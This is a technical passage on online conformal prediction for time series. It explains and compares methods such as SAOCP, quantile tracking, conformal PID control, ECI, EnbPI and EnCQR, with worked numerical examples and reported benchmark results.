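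The experiments used 4,227 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, with forecasts up to 30 days ahead and 120 test days per series. The table shows the results for gradient-boosted trees, averaged over series scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The last column is the largest deviation from 90% coverage in any 20-day window.

| Method | Coverage | Width | Worst 20-day deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
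| Split conformal, all past scores | 76.9% | 0.184 | 0.466 |
| DtACI | 84.6% | 0.169 | 0.308 |
| DtACI, moving the threshold | 87.5% | 0.169 | 0.240 |
| SF-OGD alone | 87.3% | 0.173 | 0.246 |
| SAOCP | 86.9% | 0.162 | 0.213 |

No method reached 90% coverage. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 10%, the worst deviation would be about 0.13, and SAOCP came closest to that value. Most of SAOCP's advantage over DtACI in coverage and local deviation comes from moving the threshold instead of the level. The experts' lifetimes improved the results further and made the intervals about 4% narrower.

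In simulations with correlated errors, Susmann and colleagues found that SAOCP's coverage was slightly too low and that its interval widths changed much more from step to step than those of the other methods. A likely cause is that SF-OGD's first step is always full size (0.58R at the recommended setting), whether or not the interval contained the outcome.

### Removing the step size altogether

Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, replace the step size with a betting scheme. Their method, UP-OCP, starts with a wealth of W = 1. At step t, let m be the number of misses so far plus one half, divided by t. The threshold is

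W(m − α)/(α(1 − α)).

A miss multiplies the wealth by m/α, and a hit multiplies it by (1 − m)/(1 − α). At α = 0.1, the first threshold is 4.4 in the units of the data. After hits at steps 1 and 2, the threshold at step 3 is 0.34. A miss at step 3 raises the threshold at step 4 to 2.4. Repeated misses make the wealth grow exponentially, so the threshold can reach any scale without a step size chosen for that scale.

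The coverage proof uses linearised regret, which replaces each pinball loss with its tangent line at the chosen threshold. Low linearised regret guarantees coverage, unlike low ordinary regret. The tangent slopes add up to the number of misses allowed minus the actual number. If this sum were large, some fixed threshold would have a much lower total linearised loss than the method, so the method's linearised regret would be high. For α = 0.1 and scores of at most 10, the bound on the coverage error is 6.2 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.9 after 10,000. A similar bound holds even if the scores grow as a power of t.

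The formula also gives a positive threshold only when the miss rate m is above the target α. Whenever m falls below α, UP-OCP issues an empty set, which is certain to miss. It can therefore give informative intervals only while it misses slightly too often.

The main experiment of Liu and colleagues, on ten years of American Express share prices with a 95% coverage target, shows this tendency. UP-OCP covered 93.2% with a median width of 11.5, and DtACI covered 95.6% with a median width of 12.6. At least 10% of DtACI's intervals were infinite, while UP-OCP had none. DtACI's infinite intervals are unsurprising at α = 0.05, since a single miss from the target level makes the next interval infinite for the versions with γ = 0.064 and γ = 0.128. UP-OCP's smaller median width is partly due to its lower coverage, but it also had the smallest average width at equal coverage among the methods with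 finite averages. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the betting approach to coverage within groups.

### Out-of-date calibration scores

No step size can correct outdated calibration scores. When ACI refits its forecasting model after a change, it usually keeps the errors that earlier versions of the model made. Jun and Ohn argue that AgACI, DtACI and SAOCP adapt slowly for this reason. After every new observation, their method recomputes the error at each point in a recent window, using a model fitted without that point.

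Refitting the model once per point would generally be far too slow. For kernel ridge regression and similar methods, however, a point's leave-one-out error equals its ordinary error divided by 1 − h, where h is the weight of the point's own outcome in its fitted value, so one fit gives all the errors. In the reported experiments, the intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods, with coverage close to the target. The method's speed depends on this formula, so it doesn't extend to arbitrary models, and it still uses an ACI-type rule to set the level.

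## Updating the threshold directly

ACI adjusts a level and then looks up the matching quantile of past scores. If those scores are few or out of date, even the right level gives a poor threshold. Quantile tracking instead moves the threshold directly, up after a miss and down after a hit. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) built a larger family of methods on this rule in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*.

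### Quantile tracking

The rule is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

Like the ACI update, it is a gradient-descent step on the pinball loss, with the threshold as the forecast and the score as the outcome. The step size η is in the same units as the scores. For example, if a model forecasts electricity demand in megawatts, with α = 0.1 and η = 5 megawatts, a miss raises the threshold by 4.5 megawatts and a hit lowers it by 0.5. The table shows a made-up example that starts with a threshold of 42.

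| Step | Threshold q_t | Score | Outcome | Change in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0 | 30 | hit | −0.5 |
| 2 | 41.5 | 55 | miss | +4.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 90 | miss | +4.5 |
| 4 | 50.5 | 20 | hit | −0.5 |
| 5 | 50.0 | | | |

The long-run bound requires that all scores lie between 0 and some number B, and that the first threshold does too. A threshold of B or more cannot produce a miss, so the next one is lower. A negative threshold gives an empty interval, which always misses, so the next one is higher. The threshold therefore stays between −αη and B + (1 − α)η. Adding up the updates, as in the proof for ACI, gives

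(err_1 + … + err_T) − αT = (q_{T+1} − q_1)/η,

so the miss rate differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). If no error exceeds 200 megawatts, this is 41/T in the example, or 4.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps. Since the run starts at 42 and the threshold never exceeds 204.5, there can be at most 132 misses in those 1,000 steps. A forecaster needs B to calculate the bound but not to run the method.

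### Finite intervals and the scale of the scores

Quantile tracking widens the interval by a fixed amount after each miss, so the interval stays finite. ACI applies the same rule to the ranks of the scores, so the scores don't need an upper limit, but the intervals can be infinite.

But the guarantee fails if the scores grow without limit. On the series that climbs by one unit a day, the threshold must rise by one unit a day on average, which requires a miss rate of 0.1 + 1/η. With η = 5, the intervals miss 30% of the time. With η = 1, even a miss every day raises the threshold by only 0.9 a day, so it falls further behind the scores. ACI covers 88% of outcomes on this series, but only by using infinite intervals.

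The step size must also suit the scale of the scores, which can change. Suppose that for the website whose traffic tripled, the largest error before the video was 2,000 visitors, the threshold was 1,500 and every later error is 20,000. A fixed step of 200 leads to 103 consecutive misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead set η to a tenth of the largest score in a recent window. The first miss then increases the step to 2,000, and the run of misses lasts 11 days, compared with 13 for ACI.

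They compared quantile tracking with ACI on Amazon's daily share price from 2006 to 2014. At the usual step sizes, both had roughly correct coverage, but ACI's oscillated more. With larger steps, both kept local coverage very close to 90%, but ACI did so by frequently issuing infinite intervals. They also tried a clipped version of ACI, which limits the threshold to the largest score so far. Across four forecasting models and two pairs of step sizes, quantile tracking had the smaller average width in all eight comparisons, with coverage within 1.3 percentage points of clipped ACI's. The difference in width ranged from less than 1% to 39%.

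*Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that when a forecaster tracks several coverage levels separately, the intervals need not be nested. Suppose the 80% threshold is 40, the 90% threshold is 42 and η is 5 for both. A score of 41 is a miss at the 80% level and a hit at the 90% level, so the thresholds become 44 and 41.5. The 80% interval is now wider than the 90% interval.

### Conformal PID control

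Engineers use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers to keep a quantity such as a room's temperature near a target. The proportional part responds to the current error, the integral part to the sum of past errors, and the derivative part to where the error is heading. In conformal PID control, the controlled quantity is the miss rate, and quantile tracking is the proportional part.

The integral part uses the number of excess misses, E_t = (err_1 + … + err_t) − αt. Quantile tracking already responds to this sum, since its threshold always equals q_1 + ηE_t. Conformal PID control allows a nonlinear response, so that small imbalances have little effect and large ones a strong effect. The general rule is

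q_{t+1} = q̂_{t+1} + r_t(E_t),

where q̂_{t+1} is any forecast of the next threshold from past data and r_t is called a saturation function. Suppose the difference between a score and its forecast threshold always lies between −b and b. The function must then be at least b whenever E_t reaches c·h(t), and at most −b whenever E_t falls to −c·h(t). Here c is a constant and h(t) is a limit that may grow, but more slowly than t.

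Under this condition, the coverage error after T steps is at most (c·h(T) + 1)/T. Once the excess reaches c·h(t), the threshold is above every possible score, so the next outcome is a hit and the excess falls. While the excess is below that limit, a single miss can add at most 1 − α to it. The same argument works in the other direction. The bound holds however bad the forecasts q̂ are, as long as the differences stay within the assumed range.

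For unbounded scores b is infinite, so the saturation function must be able to reach infinity. Angelopoulos and colleagues use

r_t(E) = K·tan(E·log t/(C·t)),

and set it to plus or minus infinity once the argument of the tangent leaves the range from −π/2 to π/2. K puts the correction on the scale of the scores, and C determines how many excess misses the method tolerates. With C = 0.544, after 1,000 steps 20 excess misses add 0.26K to the threshold, 60 add 0.95K and 100 add 3.2K. At 124 the interval becomes infinite. The integral part therefore brings back ACI's infinite intervals, though only after a much larger imbalance.

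This value of C comes from the paper's rule of thumb for limiting the loss of coverage to 1 percentage point over 1,000 steps. But the rule rounds one of its terms up to a whole number, and the resulting guarantee allows a loss of about 12 points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the integral part on Google's share price, giving quantile tracking a deliberately small step size. Adding the integral part stabilised coverage for most of the series, but the oscillations grew towards the end. They attribute this partly to the sum over all past errors, which can be close to zero even when recent coverage is poor. The correction also weakens with time, so twenty excess misses add 0.26K after 1,000 steps but only 0.03K after 10,000. One remedy they suggest is to sum only the errors in a recent window.

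### Forecasting the next score

The first two parts react only after the intervals have started to miss the true values. The third part, the scorecaster, is a second model that predicts the appropriate quantile of the next score. It helps when the original model's errors follow a pattern that the original model has not captured.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California. The forecasts came from the ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble's 80% intervals missed the actual number of deaths in eight of ten weeks. Most of the models in the ensemble ignored links between states, although the wave hit many states at about the same time. The scorecaster used recent errors, cases and deaths from all 50 states, and reduced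 the number of misses from eight to three.

Over the full two years, the ensemble already covered 82% of outcomes. Conformal PID control covered 86%, with intervals 37% wider on average. The main benefit was that misses were less clustered, with the longest run of consecutive misses falling from six to two.

The improvement was clearer for electricity demand in New South Wales. A neural network forecast a whole day of half-hourly demand at once, and its errors varied with the time of day. The scorecaster was a simple seasonal model. With demand scaled between 0 and 1, the median interval width was 0.175, compared with 0.426 for ACI, and both methods covered about 90%. At least a tenth of ACI's intervals were infinite. The comparison does not separate the effect of the scorecaster from that of the other two parts, and Angelopoulos and colleagues expect such large gains only when the original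 forecasts are poor.

If the scores contain no pattern, the scorecaster's predictions only add noise, which makes coverage less stable and intervals wider. This happened in some of the runs on Amazon's share price with an off-the-shelf scorecaster. A forecaster who can improve the original model may not need a scorecaster. Fasel (2025), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction*, left it out for this reason when predicting simulated populations of predators and prey. The proportional and integral parts reached the 90% coverage target, as did EnbPI. Their intervals were very wide at first, because the early forecasts were inaccurate, but adapted quickly, while EnbPI's changed more gradually.

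### Decaying step sizes

With a fixed step size, the threshold keeps moving even if the distribution of the scores never changes. Suppose the scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.05. The correct threshold is 0.9, but the threshold in use fluctuates around it with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The coverage probability of a single interval therefore typically differs from 90% by about 5 percentage points.

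Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove the more extreme result that, on independent data, a tracker with a fixed step will infinitely often have a coverage probability arbitrarily close to 0, and infinitely often one arbitrarily close to 1. These extremes can still be extremely rare, and the constant fluctuation matters far more in practice. In the example, a fall from 0.9 to zero without a miss takes 180 hits in a row, which has a probability of about 10^−85.

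One remedy is to shrink the step size over time, for example with η_t = t^(−0.6). On independent data, the threshold then converges to the right quantile if that quantile is unique and two other conditions hold.

- The step sizes add up to infinity, so the threshold can reach the right value from any starting point.
- Their squares have a finite sum, so the random effects of hits and misses eventually die out.

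The forecasting model can keep learning as long as the distribution of its scores converges. In the example with evenly spread scores, the standard deviation of the threshold falls to about 0.013 after 10,000 steps.

The method also keeps a long-run guarantee for arbitrary bounded scores. If the step sizes never increase, the coverage error after T steps is at most (B + η_1)/(η_T·T). When the updates are divided by their step sizes and summed, the intermediate thresholds no longer cancel exactly, but the remainder is limited because the threshold stays within a bounded range. For scores of at most 1 and η_t = t^(−0.6), the bound is 5 percentage points after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.2 points for a fixed step of 0.05.

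A small step size also makes the threshold slow to adapt when the series changes. After 10,000 time steps, a miss raises the threshold by only 0.0036. If the scores suddenly jump to 0.4 above the threshold, more than 100 misses follow in a row. A forecaster who suspects a change can reset the step size to a larger value, and a more general version of the theorem covers such resets. With N resets, the coverage error is at most (2N + 1)(B + η_max)/(η_min·T), where η_max and η_min are the largest and smallest step sizes used. Long-run coverage is still correct if resets are rare enough and the step sizes do not shrink too fast.

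Angelopoulos and colleagues compared decaying and fixed step sizes on electricity demand and on a shuffled set of 45,000 images. They used held-out data to estimate the coverage probability at each time step. This probability stayed close to 90% with decaying step sizes but oscillated with a fixed step size of 0.05. The estimate is easier to interpret for the images, which all come from one distribution, than for demand, whose distribution changes.

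The ranking reversed for coverage over windows of 1,000 time steps, which was closer to 90% with the fixed step size. But coverage with the decaying step sizes fluctuated no more than it did with the best constant threshold chosen in hindsight. Even ideal intervals sometimes miss several times in a row by chance, and a fixed step size then makes the next interval too wide. Very steady local coverage can therefore be a sign of overcorrection.

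The convergence result assumes independent data. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization*, Areces, Mohri and colleagues (2025) model the distribution of the errors directly and prove that coverage approaches the target at every time step for a wider class of random processes.

### Using the size of the error

In the electricity run above, the threshold rose by 4.5 megawatts after a miss by 13.5 and again after a miss by 44. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* proposes a method, ECI, that also uses the distance d_t = s_t − q_t between the score and the threshold. The update is

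q_{t+1} = q_t + η[err_t − α + d_t·f′(d_t)],

where f′ is the slope of the S-shaped function f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The extra term is positive after a miss and negative after a hit. At α = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.92 after a miss by 0.1 units, 1.12 after a miss by 1.5 and 0.90 after a miss by 10. The term fades for large distances so that a single outlier doesn't distort the threshold, which means that it also gives almost no help when a change point causes very large errors.

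The extra term can move long-run coverage away from its target. With a fixed step size, summing the updates shows that the miss rate minus α approaches the negative of the extra term's average. Most outcomes are hits, for which the term is negative. For example, after a hit with 1.5 units to spare, the threshold falls more than three times as fast as under plain tracking. Unless large positive terms after misses offset these drops, the intervals become too narrow.

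The paper proves two coverage results, but neither offers much protection in practice. One requires a step size more than 20 times the largest possible score at α = 0.1, which raises the threshold so high after a single miss that the next nine outcomes must be hits. Dupuy, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* that such large steps produce the coverage artificially. The other result allows any step size but adds a permanent error of at least cB, where c sets the steepness of f. To keep this error below 1 percentage point, c must be so small that the extra term has almost no effect.

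In the paper's own experiments, coverage was nevertheless close to the 90% target, and all the methods in the table covered between 89.3% and 90.7% of outcomes. The table shows average interval widths for share prices and electricity demand. AR is a simple model that uses the last three values, and Prophet models trend and seasonal patterns.

| Method | Amazon, AR | Google, AR | Electricity, AR | Electricity, Prophet |
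|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile tracking, fixed step | 19.10 | 33.76 | 0.133 | 0.433 |
| Quantile tracking, decaying step | 20.23 | 46.53 | 0.122 | 0.531 |
| Conformal PID control | 59.22 | 64.88 | 0.434 | 0.207 |
| ECI | 17.12 | 19.95 | 0.117 | 0.384 |
| ECI with cutoff | 16.91 | 19.84 | 0.118 | 0.405 |

Conformal PID control had by far the widest intervals with AR forecasts and the narrowest with Prophet. This fits the view that a scorecaster helps only when the errors of the original forecasts follow a pattern.

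ECI gave narrower intervals than quantile tracking in all four columns, but the extra term may not be the main reason. The version with a cutoff did about as well, even though it uses the term only when the distance exceeds the entire range of recent scores, which should seldom happen. Both versions of ECI also scaled their step size to the recent scores, unlike the fixed-step tracker. The paper reports the best results over a range of step sizes, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which step size to choose.

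When Dupuy and colleagues ran ECI, it covered only 82% or 83% of outcomes for Microsoft's share price and 78% for temperatures in Delhi. Unlike in the original experiments, the intervals were symmetric, and they used the step size that gave ECI its best coverage. By the argument above, coverage of 78% corresponds to an average extra term of about −0.12, which is plausible because the term can be as low as −0.22.

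Their own method, relevance-aware thresholding, replaces the hit-or-miss indicator with a smooth function of the distance. In its simplest form the function is

f(v·d_t/μ_t − ln((1 − α)/α)),

where f is the same S-shaped function, v controls the steepness and μ_t is the size of the average distance over the last 100 steps. Dividing by μ_t removes the dependence on units. The function equals α when the score lies exactly on the threshold, so the threshold then stays where it is.

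If this function replaced every hit-or-miss indicator, the method would control the average of the function instead of the miss rate. In their main experiments with conformal PID control, Dupuy and colleagues used it only in the proportional part. The integral part still counts actual misses, so the long-run guarantee remains. On Delhi temperatures, the change reduced the average interval width from 9.41 to 9.04 degrees with one forecasting model and from 10.88 to 7.38 with another, with coverage of 90% or 91%. On Amazon's share price with the second model, the average width increased slightly.

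They also used the new function in ECI's extra term, which brought coverage on the temperature data back to 90% and widened the intervals from 3.71 to 5.41 degrees with the second model. The new function makes the extra term asymmetric. At α = 0.1, the term is never below −0.04 after a hit but can reach 0.64 after a miss, so the rare misses can balance the frequent hits.

In *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting*, Du, Luo and Aickelin (2026) also criticise ECI for making too little use of large errors. Their extra term grows with the distance instead of fading. To prevent overreaction, they subtract a second term based on the distance between the score and the ordinary quantile of recent scores. This second term is strongest for small distances, which are more likely to come from random noise than from a real change. They report narrower intervals than existing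 methods in most of their tests on three simulated and five real datasets. Their coverage bound, like ECI's, contains an error that does not vanish over time, which they describe as a trade-off for greater stability.

### Combining several PID controllers

Conformal PID control has three main settings: the step size η and the constants K and C. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) combine controllers with different settings, much as DtACI combines versions of ACI. Their method, PID-Expert, uses a weighted average of the controllers' thresholds. It combines either 343 controllers (seven values for each setting) or 729 (nine values each). The controllers share the same forecasts and scorecaster, but each responds to its own misses.

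It defines each controller's loss as the width of its interval, divided by a typical width, plus a penalty λ_t if the interval missed, whereas DtACI uses pinball loss. The penalty starts at zero. It rises by 0.018 when the combined interval misses and falls by 0.002 when it hits, but never below zero. If the combined intervals miss too often, the penalty grows and the weights shift towards controllers with fewer misses. A sharing step like DtACI's prevents any weight from getting too close to zero.

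The penalty also yields a coverage bound. Each excess miss adds 0.02 to λ, so the miss rate after T steps is at most α + λ_T/(0.02T). The bound is useful only if λ grows more slowly than T. Liu and colleagues prove that it does if a high λ always pushes the probability of a miss below α. This condition depends on the controllers and the data, and it fails if every controller in the library misses too often. The bound also doesn't rule out overcoverage.

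In a simulation with 343 controllers, the standard conformal PID settings gave 90.4% coverage and an average width of 0.360. PID-Expert gave 90.3% and 0.352. Of the controllers with at least 90% coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals had an average width of 0.348, but one could identify it only afterwards. Averaging all the controllers equally gave wider intervals than the standard settings, at 0.363. Always using the controller with the highest weight reduced coverage to 89.5%.

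On a year of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, PID-Expert's intervals were 4.8% to 6.6% narrower than those of standard conformal PID control, depending on the forecasting model. On electricity demand in the Chinese city of Ordos, they were 1.7% to 3.3% narrower. Coverage was between 89.6% and 90.1% in all eight cases.

On simulated series with changing means, PID-Expert's intervals were 8% to 14% narrower than DtACI's, but DtACI's were slightly narrower on the stationary series. On the bicycle and electricity data, Liu and colleagues also compared a scaled version of the Winkler score, which combines width with a penalty for misses. The scores ranged from about 2.8 to 6.0 and never differed by more than 0.03 between the two methods, although PID-Expert used a library of 729 PID controllers and DtACI used nine versions of ACI.

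## Ensemble batch prediction intervals: the algorithm

Ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI) keep the target error rate fixed and set the interval's width from recent forecast errors, replacing old errors with new ones. Unlike ACI and quantile tracking, which widen the next interval after a miss, EnbPI does not use hits and misses. Split conformal prediction with a moving window also updates its errors this way, but it needs a separate calibration set to start from. EnbPI gets its first errors from the training data by fitting an ensemble of models and forecasting each training point only with the models that did not train on it.

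Xu and Xie introduced EnbPI in *Conformal prediction interval for dynamic time-series* (2021). They describe it more fully in *Conformal prediction for time series*, first released in 2020 and later extended. They write each outcome as Y_t = f(X_t) + ε_t, where f is an unknown function and ε_t is an error. The algorithm in the extended version has six steps.

1. Draw B bootstrap samples. Each consists of T random draws, with replacement, from the T training points, so it contains some points several times and others not at all.
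2. Fit the forecasting model once to each sample.
3. For each training point, average the forecasts of the models whose samples did not contain it. The outcome minus this average is the point's leave-one-out residual. It keeps its sign.
4. For a new input, compute the same leave-one-out average for each of the T training points, and take the mean of these T forecasts as the centre of the interval.
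5. Consider all pairs of residual quantiles at levels β and 1 − α + β, with β between 0 and α. Choose the pair that lies closest together and add both values to the centre.
6. After every s outcomes, add their forecast errors to the list of residuals and delete the s oldest. Then return to step 4.

The user can replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which are less sensitive to outliers. Xu and Xie found that 20 to 50 models were enough.

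### Out-of-sample errors without a calibration set

A single random draw misses a given training point with probability 1 − 1/T, so all T draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/T)^T, which is about 37% unless T is very small. With B = 25, an average of about nine models did not train on a given point, and the number is usually between 5 and 14. The chance that every model trained on the point is about 1 in 100,000. Stocker and colleagues' version of the algorithm uses all the models in that case.

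Each model trains on only about 63% of the points, but any nine models together train on practically all of them. A forecaster with 1,000 observations can use all of them for training and still obtain 1,000 out-of-sample errors. Split conformal prediction might use 500 for training and 500 for calibration, a loss of data that matters most when the series is short.

These residuals come from an average of about nine models, whereas a new forecast draws on all 25. Averaging more models usually makes a forecast more accurate, so the residuals tend to be slightly larger than actual forecast errors.

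Serial dependence can make the leave-one-out residuals too small. The days before and after the omitted day remain in the training data, so a flexible model with the date among its inputs can interpolate between them. For a random walk whose daily steps have a standard deviation of 1, interpolation gives errors with a standard deviation of 0.71, but the errors of any next-day forecast have a standard deviation of at least 1. If the steps are Gaussian, a 90% interval based on the interpolation errors would cover only about 76% of outcomes. As the window slides, actual forecast errors gradually replace these residuals.

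Resampling longer blocks would reduce the problem, because a model that did not train on a given day would usually not have trained on the neighbouring days either. Xu and Xie mention the block bootstrap, a standard method for dependent data, but they specify T blocks for T observations. Each block therefore contains one observation, which is equivalent to drawing single points, as the printed algorithm does.

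### One interval and one slide of the window

This example uses 80% intervals (α = 0.2) for electricity demand and a window of only 11 residuals. The residuals, in megawatts from oldest to newest, are 12, −8, 3, −35, 6, 15, −2, 9, −20, 1 and 18. Most software places the quantile at level p in position 1 + 10p of the sorted list, interpolating where necessary. The search in step 5 then needs to compare only three pairs of quantiles, because levels in between never give a narrower interval.

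Suppose the ensemble forecasts 1,000 megawatts. The narrowest pair is −8 and 18, so the interval runs from 992 to 1,018. Demand turns out to be 1,040. With s = 1, the new residual of 40 immediately replaces the oldest, 12, in the window.

| β | Quantiles before the slide | Distance | Quantiles after the slide | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −35 and 12 | 47 | −35 and 15 | 50 |
| 0.1 | −20 and 15 | 35 | −20 and 18 | 38 |
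| 0.2 | −8 and 18 | **26** | −8 and 40 | 48 |

The narrowest pair is now −20 and 18. If the next forecast is 1,010, the interval runs from 990 to 1,028. Although demand was above the first interval, only the lower end has moved away from the forecast, because extending the interval up to 40 would have added more width than extending it down to −20. Such jumps are much less common in a window of hundreds of residuals.

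The search makes the interval narrower when errors are skewed. Before the slide, a symmetric interval would have extended 18 megawatts, the 80% quantile of the absolute residuals, on each side of the prediction, so it would have been 36 megawatts wide instead of 26.

The quantiles omit the "+ 1" of split conformal prediction, which lowers coverage in small windows. If the next residual were exchangeable with the 11 in the window, it would fall between the third smallest and the largest with probability only 8/12, or 67%. For 90% intervals, the same calculation gives 88.2% with 100 residuals and 89.8% with 1,000. Choosing the narrowest pair lowers coverage a little further, because that pair tends to be where the residuals happen to lie close together.

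### The link to the jackknife+

The leave-one-out step comes from methods for exchangeable data. The jackknife fits a model T times, each time without one point, and records the error on that point. Its interval is the forecast of a model fitted to all the points, plus or minus a quantile of the T errors. Because this last model has trained on one more point than the others, the jackknife has no coverage guarantee that holds for every model and distribution.

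The jackknife+ removes the mismatch by using the leave-one-out models for the new forecast as well. Let m_i be the new forecast from the model fitted without point i, and R_i the absolute error of that model at point i. The interval runs from a low quantile of the values m_i − R_i to a high quantile of the values m_i + R_i. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) proves that its coverage is at least 1 − 2α for exchangeable data. For a 90% target this guarantees only 80%, although coverage is usually close to 90% in practice.

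For an ensemble of B models and T training points, the jackknife+ requires B × T model fits, because it refits the ensemble once for each point left out. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (Kim, Xu and Barber, 2020) reduces this to B fits by reusing the same bootstrap models for every point, as EnbPI does in steps 1 to 3. With 1,000 training points and 25 models, the number of fits falls from 25,000 to 25. The number of model evaluations needed for 1,000 new forecasts also falls, from about 25 million to 50,000.

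Kim and colleagues keep the 1 − 2α guarantee, but only if the number of models, B, is random. If B is fixed, the new point differs from the training points because no bootstrap sample could have contained it. They restore the symmetry by supposing that a larger number of samples is drawn from all T + 1 points, including the new one, and that only the samples without the new point are kept. The number kept follows a binomial distribution, so the method draws B from that distribution. Starting with 68 hypothetical samples gives 25 models on average.

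Xu and Xie show that EnbPI becomes this method, with the same guarantee, if the user draws B in the same way, never slides the window and computes the interval's two ends as in the jackknife+. The residuals must then be absolute values, although the published EnbPI algorithm stores signed ones. In normal use, EnbPI gives up this guarantee so that the window can slide. Its own coverage theorems require an accurate estimate of f and errors whose dependence fades.

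EnbPI also doesn't need to refit its B models while it runs, since each new outcome only adds one residual. The same models work for every coverage level, so a user can get 80%, 90% and 95% intervals by taking different quantiles of the residuals. Methods based on quantile regression usually have to fit new quantiles for each level.

### Differences between versions

Researchers who report results for "EnbPI" have not all run the same algorithm. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, restate the 2021 conference version, whose intervals differ from those of the extended version in both centre and width. The table compares the versions for 90% intervals.

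| Version | Centre | Distance from centre to ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 conference paper | 90% quantile of the leave-one-out forecasts | 90% quantile of the absolute residuals, both ways |
| Extended paper | Mean of the leave-one-out forecasts | Narrowest pair of signed quantiles |
| Stocker and colleagues | Mean of all B models' forecasts | 90% quantile of the absolute residuals, both ways |

The centres in the last two rows are almost the same because each leave-one-out forecast averages some of the models, and every model is included in about the same number of these averages.

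The 2021 centre is always higher. Suppose the 25 models' forecasts for one day have a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. The leave-one-out averages then have a standard deviation of about 2.6 megawatts, and their 90% quantile is about 3.4 megawatts above their mean. This shift is harmless if typical errors are much larger than it, but it serves no purpose in a symmetric interval. The shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√B as the number of models, B, grows.

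In their simulations, Stocker and colleagues fitted the 25 models to one block of data and took the initial residuals from the next block. This brings back the calibration split that EnbPI was designed to avoid, so the simulations test the ensemble and the sliding window but not the leave-one-out step.

### What adapts and what stays fixed

EnbPI adapts the width of its intervals to new errors but does not refit the models. If the models become outdated, it can only adjust the intervals to cover their errors.

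For the website whose traffic tripled to 30,000 visitors a day, intervals based on a window of 334 residuals miss for about five weeks, as they did with split conformal prediction. After that, a symmetric interval must extend about 20,000 visitors on both sides of the outdated forecast of 10,000, and it stays that wide until someone refits the models.

Signed residuals eventually do better. After about ten months, nine tenths of the window dates from after the video, and the narrowest pair of quantiles lies entirely among the new errors. Both quantiles are then close to +20,000, so the interval is a narrow band around 30,000. Unlike the symmetric versions, the extended version can therefore correct a constant bias in the forecast, though very slowly.

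Xu and Xie tested a change point in three simulated series of 2,000 observations. They trained the models on the first 600, changed the function f after observation 1,200 and shortened the window to 100 residuals. They also refitted the models on the first 60 observations after the change. The intervals covered most outcomes before the change and after the refit, but not in the 60 steps between. The intervals also became much wider in those steps, and Xu and Xie suggest using this widening as an alarm for change points. In this test, they assumed that the date of the change was known, and the algorithm did not detect it.

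A forecaster can account for predictable changes by adding the time of day or a trend to the model's inputs. If outcomes are missing, the window contains the latest available residuals.

### Simulations and the test without sliding

Xu and Xie's main simulations used 1,000 observations for training and 1,000 for testing. They used 95% intervals, fitted 50 models and moved the window forward after each outcome.

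| Function f | Errors | Forecasting model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Independent, skewed | Linear regression |
| Linear in past values, mostly zero coefficients | Independent, skewed | Lasso |
| Nonlinear in past values | AR(1), coefficient 0.6 | Neural network |

Coverage was close to 95% in all three cases, even with smaller training sets, and the interval widths approached those of the ideal interval as the training set grew. Xu and Xie also estimated conditional coverage at the first test point by redrawing its error 100 times, and again found it close to the target. An estimate from 100 draws has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

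These simulations were favourable to EnbPI because the errors had the same spread at every input, so a single width could give correct conditional coverage everywhere. In the AR(1) case, correcting each forecast for the previous error would still have made the intervals about 20% narrower.

If the spread of the errors depends on the inputs, Xu and Xie recommend estimating it with a second model and scaling the residuals accordingly. In a simulation with uneven noise and a 90% coverage target, this version covered 88% of outcomes when trained on a tenth of the data and 90% when trained on at least four tenths.

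To test how much sliding the window matters, Xu and Xie turned it off on hourly solar radiation data from Atlanta, training the models on January to March and testing them on the rest of the year. Coverage at individual hours of the day was clearly worse than with a window that slid every five forecasts, which had given 85% to 90%. Missing data cannot explain the worse coverage, because the run without sliding had complete data, while the sliding run had lost a quarter of its observations at random. Radiation levels in summer are very different from those in the training months, and without sliding, the interval width depended on residuals from winter and early spring all year.

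Even with sliding, coverage over 30-day windows was much worse around August. Recent residuals thus helped, but they did not make up for the lack of summer data in the models' training sets.

### EnCQR: an ensemble of quantile regressions

Between updates, EnbPI's intervals all have the same width, whatever the input. A solar farm produces nothing at night and variable amounts at midday, so a daily update gives intervals that are far too wide at night. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen, 2022) combines EnbPI with conformalized quantile regression (CQR) to solve this. The combined method, EnCQR, keeps the leave-one-out residuals and the sliding window but makes three changes.

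- Each model forecasts a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome instead of a single value.
- The training data for each model is an unbroken stretch of the series, and the B stretches do not overlap. The leave-one-out forecast for a point averages the models from the other B − 1 stretches.
- Each end of the interval has its own list of scores and its own correction, whereas CQR uses one list for both ends.

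Training each model on a separate stretch of the series keeps a point's neighbours out of the models that forecast it, except near the boundaries. Jensen and colleagues discard every training sequence that crosses a boundary, so the number lost is about B times the input length. With three stretches, a year of hourly data and a week of inputs, 504 of 8,760 residuals are lost. Each model is also trained on only a third of the data, so EnCQR suits long series.

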